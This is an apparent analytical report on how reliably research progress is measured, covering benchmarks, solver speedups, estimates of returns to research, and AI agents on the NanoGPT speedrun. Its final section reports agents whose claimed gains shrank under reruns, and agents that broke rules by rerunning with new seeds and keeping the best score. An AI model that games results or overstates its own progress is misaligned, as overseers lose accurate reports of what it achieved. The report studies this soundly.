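No newer loss beat the contrastive loss on birds. The best newer losses were 3.7 points ahead on cars and 3.1 points ahead on products, well outside the confidence intervals. The field had therefore made some progress in 13 years, but far less than its papers claimed. CosFace and ArcFace came from face recognition research, and metric-learning papers had consistently left them out of their comparisons.

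Musgrave and colleagues trace some of the low scores for the old losses to a 2016 paper. From a batch of 32 images, its code used only 16 of the 496 possible pairs. It also set the triplet margin to 1, when the best value tends to be about 0.1. Most later papers cited the low numbers instead of running the old losses themselves.

Other papers changed the network along with the loss. One widely cited 2017 paper used ResNet-50, while its competitors had used the older GoogleNet. Before any metric-learning training, ResNet-50 found a correct neighbor for 43.5% of the car images, against 33.9% for GoogleNet. Most papers also chose their settings by their scores on the test images.

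The rerun may have favored some losses over others, because Musgrave and colleagues used one network, one batch size and one learning rate for that network throughout. When they raised the batch size from 32 to 256, FastAP, the worst of the newer losses in the table, did as well as the rest on the bird dataset.

Researchers still disagree about which of the two oldest losses, contrastive or triplet, works better. Zeng (2025), in *Comparing Contrastive and Triplet Loss*, found the triplet loss consistently better on four datasets, including the bird and car images on which Musgrave and colleagues had found the contrastive loss ahead.

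### Chess engines

The open-source chess program Stockfish has a public testing system called Fishtest. Volunteers' computers play the current program against a version with one proposed change, according to Stockfish's *Welcome to Fishtest*. A statistical test ends the match when the result is clear enough. Stockfish's *Creating my first test* requires developers to test each idea separately and start from the latest official version. Developers therefore can't choose a weak baseline, and faster hardware can't explain a win because both versions run on the same machine.

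The Stockfish developers tested nearly 13,000 changes for version 15 and kept the best 200, or about 1.5%. Version 15 was 36 Elo points stronger than version 14, so it would be expected to score about 55% in a match between them. It won nine times as many pairs of games as it lost. A later release, Stockfish 17.1, was up to 20 Elo points stronger than its predecessor.

Strict testing is important when developers try so many ideas. At a 5% error rate, 13,000 useless changes would produce about 650 false successes, more than three times the number kept. Volunteers played roughly a billion games in a year, or about 77,000 for each change tested. With that many games, the standard error of a measured difference in strength is at most 1.3 Elo points. The 200 successful changes averaged only about 0.2 points each, so the measured gain between releases is much stronger evidence than any single test.

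A gain in playing strength doesn't translate directly into a compute-equivalent gain. A program might also improve more against its own earlier versions than against other programs. *Fishtest Distributed Testing Framework*, the announcement of the system on a chess programming forum, lists tests against many other engines among its features, which would detect this difference.

### Solvers for logic and integer programming

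A SAT solver decides whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran three old and three modern solvers on both a 1999 computer and a 2019 computer, giving each solver 15 minutes per problem. The table shows how many of the 200 problems at least one solver in each group solved.

| Solvers | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
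|---|---|---|
| 1996 to 2003 | 87 | 124 |
| 2016 to 2019 | 124 | 198 |

Twenty years of improvements in hardware and in software each raised the number of problems solved from 87 to 124, and together they raised it to 198. The newer software solved 37 more problems than the older software on the old computer and 74 more on the new one, so the measured progress in algorithms depends on the machine, much as the transformer's advantage over the LSTM depends on compute. MapleSat19, a modern solver that won a 2019 competition, solved only 77 problems on the 1999 computer, the fewest of the three modern solvers. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its developers had tuned it to modern hardware.

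Differences in programming skill can also distort such comparisons. Fichte and colleagues included Donald Knuth's solvers, which implement methods from several generations in a uniform style without hardware tricks. On the 2019 computer, his version of the dominant method of the early 1990s solved 4 problems, and his version of its successor solved 98.

The problems may favor the newer solvers, because developers had widely used this set for tuning. The old group may also be weaker than it should be, because BerkMin, a successful solver of the early 2000s, would not run on a modern system.

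Integer programming finds the best plan under a set of constraints when some of the quantities must be whole numbers. Linear programming is the easier case without that requirement. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) compared the best commercial solvers from around 2001 with the best from 2020 on the same computer. The newer solvers were about 50× as fast at integer programming and 9× as fast at linear programming. Faster hardware added a further speedup of about 20×.

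Koch and colleagues describe reasons their 50× estimate could be too high or too low. They ran every solver with its default settings, and if the old defaults were worse, tuning by hand would have helped the old solvers more. Vendors have also tuned recent solvers on the public benchmark problems. Both would make the estimate too high. But it also leaves out 149 problems from a current benchmark that no old solver could finish in 24 hours, which would make it too low.

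Other studies of integer programming give very different rates. Hernandez and Brown report that solvers doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years with hardware held fixed. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector (2015)* cites an estimated 780,000× speedup between 1991 and 2015. The table compares these figures with Koch and colleagues' result and with two earlier studies of CPLEX, a commercial solver, that they summarize. The yearly rates are calculated from the totals, except for Hernandez and Brown, where the total is calculated from the rate.

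| Comparison | Period | Speedup | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPLEX 1.2 and 11.0 | 1991 to 2007 | 68× | 1.3× |
| CPLEX 5.0 and 8.0 | 1997 to 2002 | 12× | 1.6× |
| Best solvers of each date, Koch and colleagues | about 2001 to 2020 | 50× | 1.2× |
| Successive releases, Hernandez and Brown | 21 years | about 680,000× | 1.9× |
| Cumulative estimate in *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* | 1991 to 2015 | 780,000× | 1.8× |

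Time limits explain part of the range. CPLEX 1.2 solved only 15% of its test problems within the limit of 30,000 seconds. Counting the rest as taking exactly 30,000 seconds makes the old solver look faster than it was. The two largest totals appear to combine the gains between successive releases, which can solve many of the same problems, so the limit distorts these totals less. The speedup also depends on the choice of problems. From CPLEX 5.0 to 8.0, it was 12× overall but 528× on problems that had taken the old version more than 27 hours.

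Some of the progress came from ideas that solver developers had neglected. A chart in *The Mathematics of László Lovász (2023)* shows an almost tenfold speedup, labeled "Mining Theoretical Backlog", from a single release that introduced cutting planes, which are extra constraints that rule out fractional solutions. As with the imported ideas in the speedrun, the speedup counts as progress in what solvers could do, though the underlying mathematics was older.

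Solvers also have paying customers. GAMS's *Progress in MINLP Solver Technology* (2022), a post from a software vendor, credits commercial competition for the steady gains in linear and integer programming. It describes work on solvers for nonlinear integer problems as more academic, but doesn't compare how fast the two kinds of solver have improved. Established vendors can't rely on an old reputation for long. *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* reports that some solvers launched since 2019 by Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Huawei are already among the top performers on public benchmarks.

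### ImageNet on new photographs

Researchers tuned image classifiers on the same ImageNet test images for almost a decade, so their gains might have been specific to those images. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 10,000 new photographs, collected from the same source by following the original procedure as closely as possible.

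Accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new images, but the ranking of the networks barely changed. AlexNet dropped from 56.5% to 44.0% and the best network from 82.9% to 72.2%, so the gap between them grew from 26.4 to 28.2 points. Across all the networks, each point gained on the old images corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new ones. On CIFAR-10, where there had probably been more tuning, it corresponded to about 1.7.

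The later networks lost less accuracy on the new photographs than the earlier ones did. If researchers had fitted their networks to the old test images, the later networks should have lost more. Recht and colleagues think the new photographs were slightly harder, and they recovered the original scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest ones. A benchmark can therefore rank methods correctly even when its absolute scores don't carry over to new data.

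The result shows that the trained networks got better. It doesn't show that newer designs caused the improvement, since a 2021 training recipe raised the accuracy of ResNet-50, a 2015 design, by more than four points. Recht and colleagues also had a weak baseline. They could find no public code that matched the published score of the leading method before neural networks, and their version's top-5 accuracy was 17% lower than the published result. They warn against treating their version as an exact reproduction.

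### Which conditions fit the cases

All of these fields had an agreed target, including the two that made little progress. MovieLens and metric learning experiments also took few resources to rerun, so outsiders could correct the published results, but the corrections took years. Hidden test data doesn't explain the difference either, since ImageNet research made real progress on test images that everyone could see.

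The best predictor is who ran the old method.

| Field | Source of the old method's score | Gain in a controlled comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Chess engines | The testing system, running the current version | 36 Elo points in one release |
| Integer programming | Vendors' own released solvers | 50× in about 20 years |
| SAT | Solver developers' own programs | 37 to 74 more problems out of 200 |
| ImageNet | Mostly the inventors' own networks | Ranking held on new images |
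| Netflix Prize | Contestants trying to win with it | Error of one basic model cut by about 0.025 |
| MovieLens 10M | Inventors of rival methods | None over a careful rerun |
| Metric learning | Inventors of rival losses, often copying earlier scores | 0 to 4 points in 13 years |

In the fields that progressed, someone usually wanted the old method to do well. MovieLens and metric learning lacked such a person. The evidence is limited, because seven cases are too few to separate the effects of five conditions that often occur together. The cases are also not a random sample, since researchers tend to rerun a field's experiments when they already suspect a problem or want to show off a success.

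Ritzert found that outdated baselines in graph machine learning were less common where a maintained leaderboard existed, which is the closest thing to a test on many datasets. They were also less common on a newer benchmark, where researchers have had less time to improve old scores, so a dataset's age may matter as well as its leaderboard. Leaderboards were not assigned to datasets at random, so other differences between the datasets could also explain the pattern.

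Outside users matter most clearly for solvers, where customers notice if a new version is slower. This helps partly because customers can compare rival solvers on their own problems. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization (2026)* describes solver progress as decades of small improvements with no single technique behind it. Such improvements can add up only if developers keep measuring them against the current best solver.

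### Faster computers and exhausted datasets

Faster hardware clearly helped the successful fields, but it does not account for all their gains. Chess and solver comparisons that hold the machine fixed still find large gains, and methods in metric learning and film recommendation hardly improved even though researchers there also had faster computers. The compute available for research is a stronger explanation. Stockfish's developers run a billion test games a year, which few fields can match, and without those games they could not have found improvements worth a fraction of an Elo point.

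Compute can also make a stagnant field look productive. Much of the gain in metric learning came from networks that other researchers had built and trained on ImageNet. Replacing GoogleNet with a newer network raised accuracy on the bird images from 41.1% to 51.1% before any metric learning. That 10-point increase is several times the gain from 13 years of new loss functions on any of the three collections.

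MovieLens still had room for improvement, so its failure to accumulate progress can't be explained by a lack of anything left to find. Rendle and colleagues added older techniques to their rerun that use information about when people rated films and which films they had watched. These techniques lowered the error by about 0.015, which is most of the size of the improvement reported from 2013 to 2017. Researchers pursuing new models had left this information unused.

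The objection is stronger for graph learning. Ritzert compared graph methods with plain neural networks that ignore the links between items. In 57.3% of the papers that reported results on the small Cornell dataset, the best known plain network beat every graph method in the paper. Some of these papers may predate the plain network that beat their methods, but if the links carry little useful information, no graph method can show real progress on Cornell. Researchers still use such datasets. In 2025, 42.4% of the conference papers that used any of five benchmark groups used the group that includes Cornell.

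Metric learning falls between the subfields that accumulate progress and those that don't. Musgrave and colleagues suggest that the datasets or the network may limit accuracy for every loss function, which would explain why tuned losses score so similarly. Researchers would need to check whether the scores differ more on larger networks or new datasets, since testing more losses on the same network can't settle the question.

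### What a forecaster can infer without a rerun

A forecaster can check for several warning signs using only published papers. The first is that the inventor of a rival method produced the score for the oldest method. In that case, the claimed gain over the oldest method deserves much less trust than the gains between newer methods, which their own inventors tuned.

Disagreement between papers is also easy to spot. MovieLens papers reported conflicting errors for the same method, so readers could tell without training a model that at least one was wrong. In a healthy field, published scores for old methods should also improve for a while, as matrix factorization's did during the Netflix Prize. If they never change, probably nobody has been tuning those methods. Similarly, a method that ranks near the top on one benchmark and near the bottom on a similar one may not have been tuned on the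 second.

In language-model research, papers on new optimizers often resemble those on MovieLens, because the researchers copied the baseline's settings instead of tuning them. Developers who pay for large training runs are more like the customers of solver companies, because they lose money if a method doesn't work. Forecasters who see weak baselines in papers should therefore lower their estimate of progress from individual ideas before lowering their estimate for the whole field.

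Good institutions make it likely that progress is real, but its rate can still be uncertain. Integer programming has strong competition, paying customers and decades of public benchmarks, yet estimates of its progress range from 1.2× to 1.9× a year. Over ten years, those rates compound to about 6× and 600×.

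## Counting papers as research input

Even with an accurate yearly rate, a forecaster can't tell how fast AI would progress if developers did more or less research. Twice as many researchers might double the rate, raise it slightly or leave it unchanged. Economists estimate the effect by comparing growth in efficiency with growth in research input. In AI, the easiest inputs to count are published papers and the people who write them. Weak baselines distort that count, because a paper with an illusory gain adds to the research input without adding to progress.

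### The research-production equation

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, use an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

growth rate of A = θ × S^λ × A^(−β)

A is efficiency, S is the research input at a given time, and θ is a constant. λ sets how much extra research speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the input doubles the growth rate, and if it is below 1, the extra researchers partly duplicate each other's work. β sets how much harder improvements become as efficiency rises. If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate that a fixed amount of research produces.

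When efficiency grows at a steady rate, the left side of the equation is constant, so the right side must be constant too. That happens only if λ times the growth rate of S equals β times the growth rate of A. Rearranging gives the returns to research:

r = λ/β = growth rate of A / growth rate of S

These are continuous growth rates, so something that doubles every year grows at 0.69 per year. In steady growth, r is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research input. Ho, in Epoch AI's newsletter, defines r using all research done so far instead of current research, but the two grow at the same rate in steady growth. Forecasters watch whether r is above 1 because, if it is, AI systems that do AI research might keep accelerating their own improvement.

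r can be high even when research is getting harder. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, calculate that keeping up the usual pace of improvement in computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Over that period, the number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35% a year. An 18-fold rise in researchers over roughly 45 years is about 6.4% a year, so r is a little above 5. Each researcher now contributes far less to the growth rate, but every doubling of research effort has come with about five doublings of transistor count.

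Some economists object that constant research effort has often produced constant absolute gains, such as the same extra weight of grain per acre each year. An essay published by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, describes this as a disagreement about how to interpret the data. The equation covers both interpretations. When λ and β both equal 1, constant effort produces constant absolute gains, and r is 1.

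### What researchers have counted

To measure research input for chips, Bloom and colleagues divided research spending by researchers' wages, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. For diseases, they counted publications and clinical trials.

Besiroglu applied the same approach to machine learning in a 2020 master's thesis. According to What's New Under the Sun's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, a newsletter article on the economics of innovation, he counted the unique authors publishing on each topic and compared them with progress on benchmarks, including 56 measures for computer vision. The number of authors in computer vision rose about tenfold, but progress did not speed up. He found the same pattern in language processing and learning from graphs.

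Erdil and colleagues estimated r for five kinds of software. For the chess program Stockfish, they used the number of tests that its volunteers ran each day. For the other four, they counted unique authors in OpenAlex, a database of scholarly papers. The table compares their estimates with the result of simply dividing the two growth rates.

| Field | Efficiency growth | Estimated r | r by simple division |
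|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 55% a year | 0.83 (standard error 0.15) | 2.4 |
| Computer vision | doubles every 9 months | 1.44 (90% interval 0.82 to 2.42) | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning, samples needed | doubles every 11 months | 1.58 (0.46 to 3.67) | 1.66 |
| SAT solvers | doubles every 2 years | 3.54 (1.28 to 6.90) | 4.17 |
| Linear programming | doubles every 6.3 years | 1.08 (0.25 to 3.10) | 1.51 |

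For Stockfish, dividing the growth of A by the growth of S gives an r almost three times the fitted value, because this formula assumes steady growth and Stockfish's inputs did not grow steadily. If a field's research input stopped growing, for example, its efficiency would keep improving, though more and more slowly, and dividing that improvement by zero input growth would give an infinite r. Erdil and colleagues avoided this problem by fitting the full equation to about 255 measurements of Stockfish's strength.

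They had no such series for the other four fields. They started from a wide range of possible values for r, with a median of 1 and a 90% interval from 0.03 to 37.5, and narrowed it using a single total for each field's progress. The narrower ranges depend on the equation being right, and a single total can't test that.

Estimates of r also depend on the estimated rates of algorithmic progress, and the baselines behind those rates are uneven. For SAT solvers, Fichte and colleagues had concluded that better algorithms helped at least as much as better hardware. Erdil and colleagues combined that conclusion with Moore's law to get a two-year doubling time, rather than measuring a speedup. For computer vision, they used the nine-month doubling time estimated by Erdil and Besiroglu. If efficiency had doubled every 16 months instead, as Hernandez and Brown found from AlexNet, simple division would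 give an r of about 0.8 instead of 1.45, assuming the same growth in authors.

It is also hard to show that the chosen input affects progress at all. Bloom and colleagues compared the number of researchers in the United States with the country's total factor productivity (output per unit of labor and capital combined). Productivity grew 1.41% a year and research input 5.15%, so dividing the two gives an r of 0.27. But the two series rise together so closely that, for estimating λ and β separately, 67 years of data are only as informative as about three independent years. Erdil and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that λ is zero, which would mean that the number of researchers has no effect. They could reject it for Stockfish (p = 0.004), but part of that relationship may exist because volunteers run more tests when the program is improving quickly.

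### When only some papers contain real gains

Let q be the share of papers that contribute a real gain. The research that counts is then qS, and the equation becomes:

growth rate of A = θ × (qS)^λ × A^(−β)

If q, the share of papers that are sound, is constant, it lowers the output per paper but doesn't affect r. A field in which one paper in ten is sound needs five times as many papers as a field in which half are sound to produce the same number of sound ones, but in both fields doubling the papers doubles the sound ones. For the same reason, it makes little difference whether a researcher counts submitted or accepted papers. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS received 21,575 submissions in 2025 and listed 5,290 posters, according to its fact sheet (NeurIPS, 2025). Counting posters instead of submissions cuts the count to about a quarter, but changes r only if the ratio between the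 two changes over time.

If q falls over time, the measured r is too low, because a growing share of the counted papers contributed nothing. Suppose that efficiency and the number of papers both double every year. A researcher who divides one growth rate by the other gets an r of 1. But if q falls by 20% a year, the number of sound papers grows only 1.6-fold a year. Its growth rate is 0.47 instead of 0.69, so the true r is 0.69 / 0.47, or 1.47.

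Weak baselines can also inflate measured efficiency growth, which raises the estimate of r. If true growth is 0.35, half the measured rate, r falls to 0.74.

| Case | Efficiency, yearly growth | Sound papers, yearly growth | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | 2× | 2× | 1 |
| q falls 20% a year | 2× | 1.6× | 1.47 |
| q falls 20% a year and true efficiency growth is half as fast | 1.41× | 1.6× | 0.74 |

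If true efficiency grows 1.6-fold a year, the two errors cancel and r is 1. Which error is larger depends on the source of the efficiency estimate. A chained estimate takes its gains from the same papers, so illusory gains inflate both the numerator and the denominator. A trend fitted to models' own scores contains few of these gains, so a falling q is the bigger concern there.

The correct value of r also depends on why q falls. Suppose q drops by 20% with every doubling of the field because crowded fields attract weaker work. The equation can then absorb the drop as a smaller λ, and an r of 1 correctly predicts what would happen if the field doubled again in the same way. The higher value of 1.47 would apply to a laboratory that doubled its research without lowering its quality. If q falls for reasons unrelated to the size of the field, an r of 1 is wrong for both the field and the laboratory.

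An error in the estimated growth rate of efficiency changes r by the same proportion. Ho notes that published estimates of r for AI software fall on both sides of 1 and assume software progress of 3× a year. If the rate is 10×, as he now thinks, r is about 2.1 times as high. He also suggests the estimates may be too high, because they credit research with the part of measured progress that comes from training ever larger models with the same few ideas. If 1.5× of a 2.83× yearly gain came from training larger versions of an unchanged transformer, research would account for about 1.9× a year, and r would be 39% lower.

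### Whether the share of sound papers is falling

Submissions to NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, grew from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, a 2.3-fold rise, or 18% a year (*Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs*, 2025). ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, received 19,797 submissions for 2026, according to a forum post (root, *ICLR 2026 Submission Storm*).

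These numbers show how sensitive r is to quality, though not what happened to quality. When the number of papers grows by only 18% a year, a q that falls 5% a year raises the true r by 45%. If q fell 20% a year, the number of sound papers would be shrinking, and the formula would give a negative r.

*What's New Under the Sun* discusses a similar objection to the work of Bloom and colleagues, that a shrinking share of research aims at the outcome they measured. Research on corn grew between 6- and 20-fold while yields kept growing at about the same rate. For research to be as productive as before, the share devoted to yields would have had to fall by 83% to 95%, which the article describes as hard to believe. The objection is harder to dismiss for AI. If progress held steady while NeurIPS submissions rose 2.3-fold, a 56% fall in q over five years would explain the whole decline in output per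 paper. That fall is large but not absurd, since many AI papers have nothing to do with saving compute. If research input is instead measured by Besiroglu's tenfold growth in authors, q would have to fall by 90%.

There is good evidence that q is below 1. In *Are We Learning Yet?* (2021), Liao, Taori and colleagues reviewed 107 survey papers from across machine learning. They found surprisingly consistent criticisms of how researchers evaluate their methods, and wrote that advances often disappear under closer scrutiny. But this doesn't show that the problem is getting worse. Armstrong and colleagues made much the same complaint about search engine research published from 1998 to 2008. If q has been low for decades, it has little effect on r.

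Machine-written papers could lower q quickly. In June 2026, NeurIPS (2026) explained that its track for position papers, which argue for a view, accepts only substantially human-written work because the track's chairs consider AI-written papers an acute risk to peer review. The rule doesn't cover the main track, where most of the claimed efficiency gains appear, and it doesn't measure how many papers machines write.

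Writing tools can lower q even if every reported result is true. If they let researchers publish 20% more papers from the same experiments, the research behind each paper falls by a sixth. If this happened once during the five years of NeurIPS figures, the estimate of r would be about 22% too low.

Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, studied 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They found that in fields that publish many papers a year, new papers entrench the central ideas instead of replacing them, and seldom disrupt existing work. They suggest that progress in large fields may be slower as a result, which would be consistent with a λ below 1 or a q that falls as a field grows.

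Citations measure attention, though, and a method can cut training compute without displacing the most cited papers. Developers have improved the transformer for years while still citing the paper that introduced it. Chu and Evans also say in their paper's supplement that they can't rule out another explanation. As a field ages, it might settle on a fruitful set of ideas and grow because of them, so time would account for both the number of papers and the concentration of citations.

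### False leads, failed ideas and rare large gains

The calculation with q assigns no value to a paper whose gain is illusory. This is too harsh, because such a paper can still inform other researchers. The claims for Sophia and other optimizers led Wen and colleagues to retune AdamW and find faster settings than the ones many papers had copied, which is real progress for anyone who had been using the copied settings.

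Failure is also a normal part of research. Stockfish's developers kept only about 1.5% of the changes they tested for one release, and Erdil and colleagues rightly counted every test as input. Other researchers can skip an experiment that openly failed, but they may spend months building on a false success. A low q is therefore less harmful when it comes from failures than when it comes from illusory gains, though in both cases r is unchanged as long as q stays constant.

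A few papers may account for most of the gains, in which case the share of sound papers is the wrong thing to measure. Epoch AI's *Power Laws in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* estimates that about one in fifty improvements on machine-learning benchmarks is more than ten times as large as recent ones. In the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues, two changes accounted for 88% of the gain in language models. Adding a thousand papers with illusory gains of 5% would hardly matter if the number of transformative ideas stayed the same.

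Large gains also make r depend on when the measurement starts and stops. Suppose efficiency grows 2.83× a year for ten years, with a single idea contributing a tenfold gain. If that idea had come just after the ten years ended, measured growth would be 2.25× a year and r would be 22% lower, with the same research input. Stockfish had such a jump in 2020, when it began using a small neural network to evaluate positions. Erdil and colleagues compared versions of their equation by fitting them to the first 80% of the data and testing them on the rest, and they chose that split so that the jump fell in the first part.

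### What other inputs hide

Every alternative to counting papers has its own blind spots.

| Input | What it hides |
|---|---|
| Papers | Unpublished work, and changes in how much research goes into each paper |
| Unique authors | Hours worked, skill, and people who do research without publishing |
| Spending divided by wages | Differences in ability, since the next person hired may be less productive than the average researcher |
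| Tests run | The thought behind each test, and tests that become cheaper to run |
| Experiment compute | The quality of the ideas tested |
| Hours of labor | Work that nobody recorded, and the compute the workers used |

Counts of papers and authors can grow at different rates. *Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?*, a forum post, uses the size of research teams and the number of works each paper cites as evidence that AI researchers need to master more existing knowledge than before. If papers doubled every year, teams grew 10% a year and each author signed as many papers as before, the number of authors would grow 2.2-fold a year. An r of 1 based on papers would then be 0.88 if based on authors.

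How the field is defined matters just as much. Erdil and colleagues counted only authors whom OpenAlex links to both computer vision and deep learning, a group that by their figures grew about 1.9-fold a year. Counting everyone who works on computer vision would give a larger group that probably grew more slowly. If it grew 30% a year, r would be 3.5 instead of 1.45. Erdil and colleagues note that narrow measures often grow much faster than broad ones when a field is new, and that they had no principled way to choose between the two.

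Hours of labor are closer to what a forecaster wants, but few people record them. METR estimates from interviews that a 1% speedup in the NanoGPT contest takes about 16 hours of work, and that this has stayed roughly stable since January 2025. If the hours needed were exactly constant, β would be zero and r would be infinite. But training time only halved over that period, so even with a β of 0.5 the hours needed for each 1% would have risen by about 41%, and METR's estimates are too rough to reliably detect a change of that size.

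Counting only labor also leaves out experiment compute, which researchers need to check whether an idea works at scale. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale. In METR's tests of AI agents on the NanoGPT program, experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, though METR thinks the agents used them inefficiently. If the number of researchers grows 1.6-fold a year, experiment compute grows fourfold, and the two matter equally, the combined input grows about 2.5-fold. With efficiency growing 2.83-fold a year, r is 2.2 if only researchers count and 1.1 if compute counts too.

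Unpublished work inside AI companies is probably the largest omission. These companies train most of the models behind the trend studies, so the measured growth in efficiency includes their discoveries, but paper counts leave out much of the research that led to them. If public and private research were equal in 2020, and public research then grew like NeurIPS submissions while private research doubled every year, total research input would have grown 17-fold by 2025, compared with 2.3-fold for papers alone. An r based on papers would then be about 3.4 times too high. That error would be much larger than the 1.47-fold correction for a falling q, and in the opposite direction. If companies' research had grown more slowly than the number of papers, r would instead be too low. Nobody outside the companies can tell whether r is too high or too low without figures for their research staff and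 the compute they spend on experiments.

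## Improvements claimed by AI research agents

An AI research agent is a language model connected to software that lets it edit code, launch experiments, read the results and choose what to try next, often for days without help. Several groups have run such agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, which has a strong baseline. The agents still report gains that don't exist because of the winner's curse, in which an agent that tries hundreds of changes will find some that look better by luck.

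### How a long search collects luck

Suppose an agent tries 100 changes to a training program and times each one once, with a timing error that has a standard deviation of 0.5%. The real effects of the changes average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.2%. On average, the change with the best time will look 1.35% faster, but its real gain will be 0.19%. The real gain is about 14% of the apparent gain, which is the variance of the real effects divided by the total variance, 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.25). The baseline has no shortfall in this example, so the sevenfold exaggeration comes entirely from selecting the best time.

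Reruns reduce the error. The table compares three procedures under the same assumptions.

| Procedure | Training runs | Apparent gain of the chosen change | Real gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run each change once | 100 | 1.35% | 0.19% |
| Run each change once, then rerun the best ten eight times each and choose by the reruns | 180 | 0.53% | 0.34% |
| Run each change eight times | 800 | 0.67% | 0.38% |

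Rerunning only the best ten gives most of the benefit with less than a quarter of the runs. The winner still looks better than it is because the agent has again picked the best of ten. An unbiased figure requires more runs of the winner alone.

The error also affects later steps. An agent that tested each change only once compares new ideas with a score 1.35% better than the baseline's, although its program is only 0.19% better. It will reject most real improvements, while useless changes stay in the program.

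### METR's runs from record 78

In July 2026 METR reported on six agents that started from speedrun record 78, a program that trains in 85.56 seconds. Each agent had 32 H100 chips and could spend up to $10,000 over five days on model use and computing. METR told the agents to explore with a few runs and confirm promising programs with eight. Afterwards it did at least 40 reruns of each program that an agent claimed as progress and of each of the three best intermediate programs for every $500 spent.

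The agents' own scores showed progress for those using OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, but the reruns showed no gain over the baseline for either. The other four agents made real gains, and the two newest models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, improved the record by about as much as one or two typical human contributions.

METR also listed the main changes in those two runs, with an estimate of each one's speedup based on the agent's own scores. The first row of the table adds up these estimates. The last row multiplies the revalidated gain by the share that the contest's maintainer would accept.

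| | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the changes, by the agent's own scores | 1.9% to 2.1% | 1.6% to 1.7% |
| Gain after METR's reruns | about 1.5% | about 1% |
| Part of that gain fit to merge | about 0.9% | about 0.5% |

Some of the drop from the first row to the second may come from overlapping changes rather than luck. Even so, counting only the mergeable gain cuts the total by a factor of two for Opus 4.8 and three for GPT-5.5.

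The maintainer would merge roughly 70% of the ideas, but these accounted for only 50% to 60% of the speedup. His favorite was GPT-5.5's faster way of loading training text, which the agent found by timing each step. He described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and less useful for other models. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, mostly combinations of a few settings. If 650 variants were all equally good, noise alone would make the best look about 3.1 standard deviations better than average.

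### The expenditure horizon

METR summarizes each run with an expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a human researcher would achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the human at smaller budgets and less at larger ones. At METR's figure of $2,500 of human labor for a 1% speedup, an agent whose progress levels off at 1% has a horizon of about $2,500. If luck still inflates the agent's measured speedup, it inflates the horizon in proportion.

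The estimated horizons run from $0 for GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 to $3,300 for Opus 4.8. They depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speedup | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Raising the human cost tenfold makes Opus 4.8's horizon 120 times longer, and the ranking of the two models reverses at the lowest cost. The $14,400 figure is also more than METR spent on a single run.

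METR thinks it has probably underestimated the human cost, which would make the horizons too short. The $2,500 figure leaves out the human contributors' computing costs and the research behind ideas they borrowed, while the agents' costs include every experiment. On the other hand, a buyer should switch from the agent to a human before the horizon, once the next dollar would buy more progress from the human.

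### Building on wins that were not real

*Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) draws its evidence from the logs of 119 existing agent runs, including eight attempts at the NanoGPT speedrun and some attempts at designing computer chips. A language model extracted each agent's verdict on its experiments, and the researchers compared the verdicts with the logged results.

| Agent's verdict | Beat the run's best so far (speedrun) | Built on by a later experiment (speedrun) | Beat the run's best so far (chip design) | Built on by a later experiment (chip design) |
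|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement | 16% | 91% | 29% | 52% |
| No improvement | 1% | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| No verdict stated | 3% | 33% | 31% | 51% |

The agents' verdicts are somewhat informative on the speedrun but give almost no information in chip design. On the speedrun, a result that an agent called an improvement was 16 times as likely to be a new best as one it dismissed. Even so, of the 324 speedrun experiments that built on an earlier one, 194 (60%) built on a claimed improvement that was not real.

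Shi and colleagues count an improvement as real if its logged result beat the run's best so far. They don't mention rerunning anything with new random seeds, yet they report that rerunning one speedrun configuration shifts the loss more than most changes do. Some of the 16% must therefore be luck. Some of the other 84% may be real improvements to the program the agent modified that failed to beat an earlier lucky score. The 16% is best read as the share of claims that agree with the agent's own log, not the share that would survive a rerun.

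Some agents also selected lucky results directly. In another set of runs, where agents had to improve a small language model, two GPT models broke the rules four times. In three of those cases, the agent reran the same recipe with different random seeds and kept the best score.

### Speedrun records credited to agents

By April 2026 the speedrun's official history credited four records to AI agents, each alongside a human. In *Aster*, Bicker (2026) reports the size of the improvement for the three earliest.

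| Record | System | Main change | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | Hiverge | Training across several chips, and the strength of connections that skip layers | 1.3% |
| 60 | Locus | A faster routine for calculating the loss | 0.9% |
| 69 | Aster | Better use of memory in low-level chip routines | 1.6% |
| 72 | Station | A higher minimum learning rate, and shorter text sequences early in training | not in Bicker's list |

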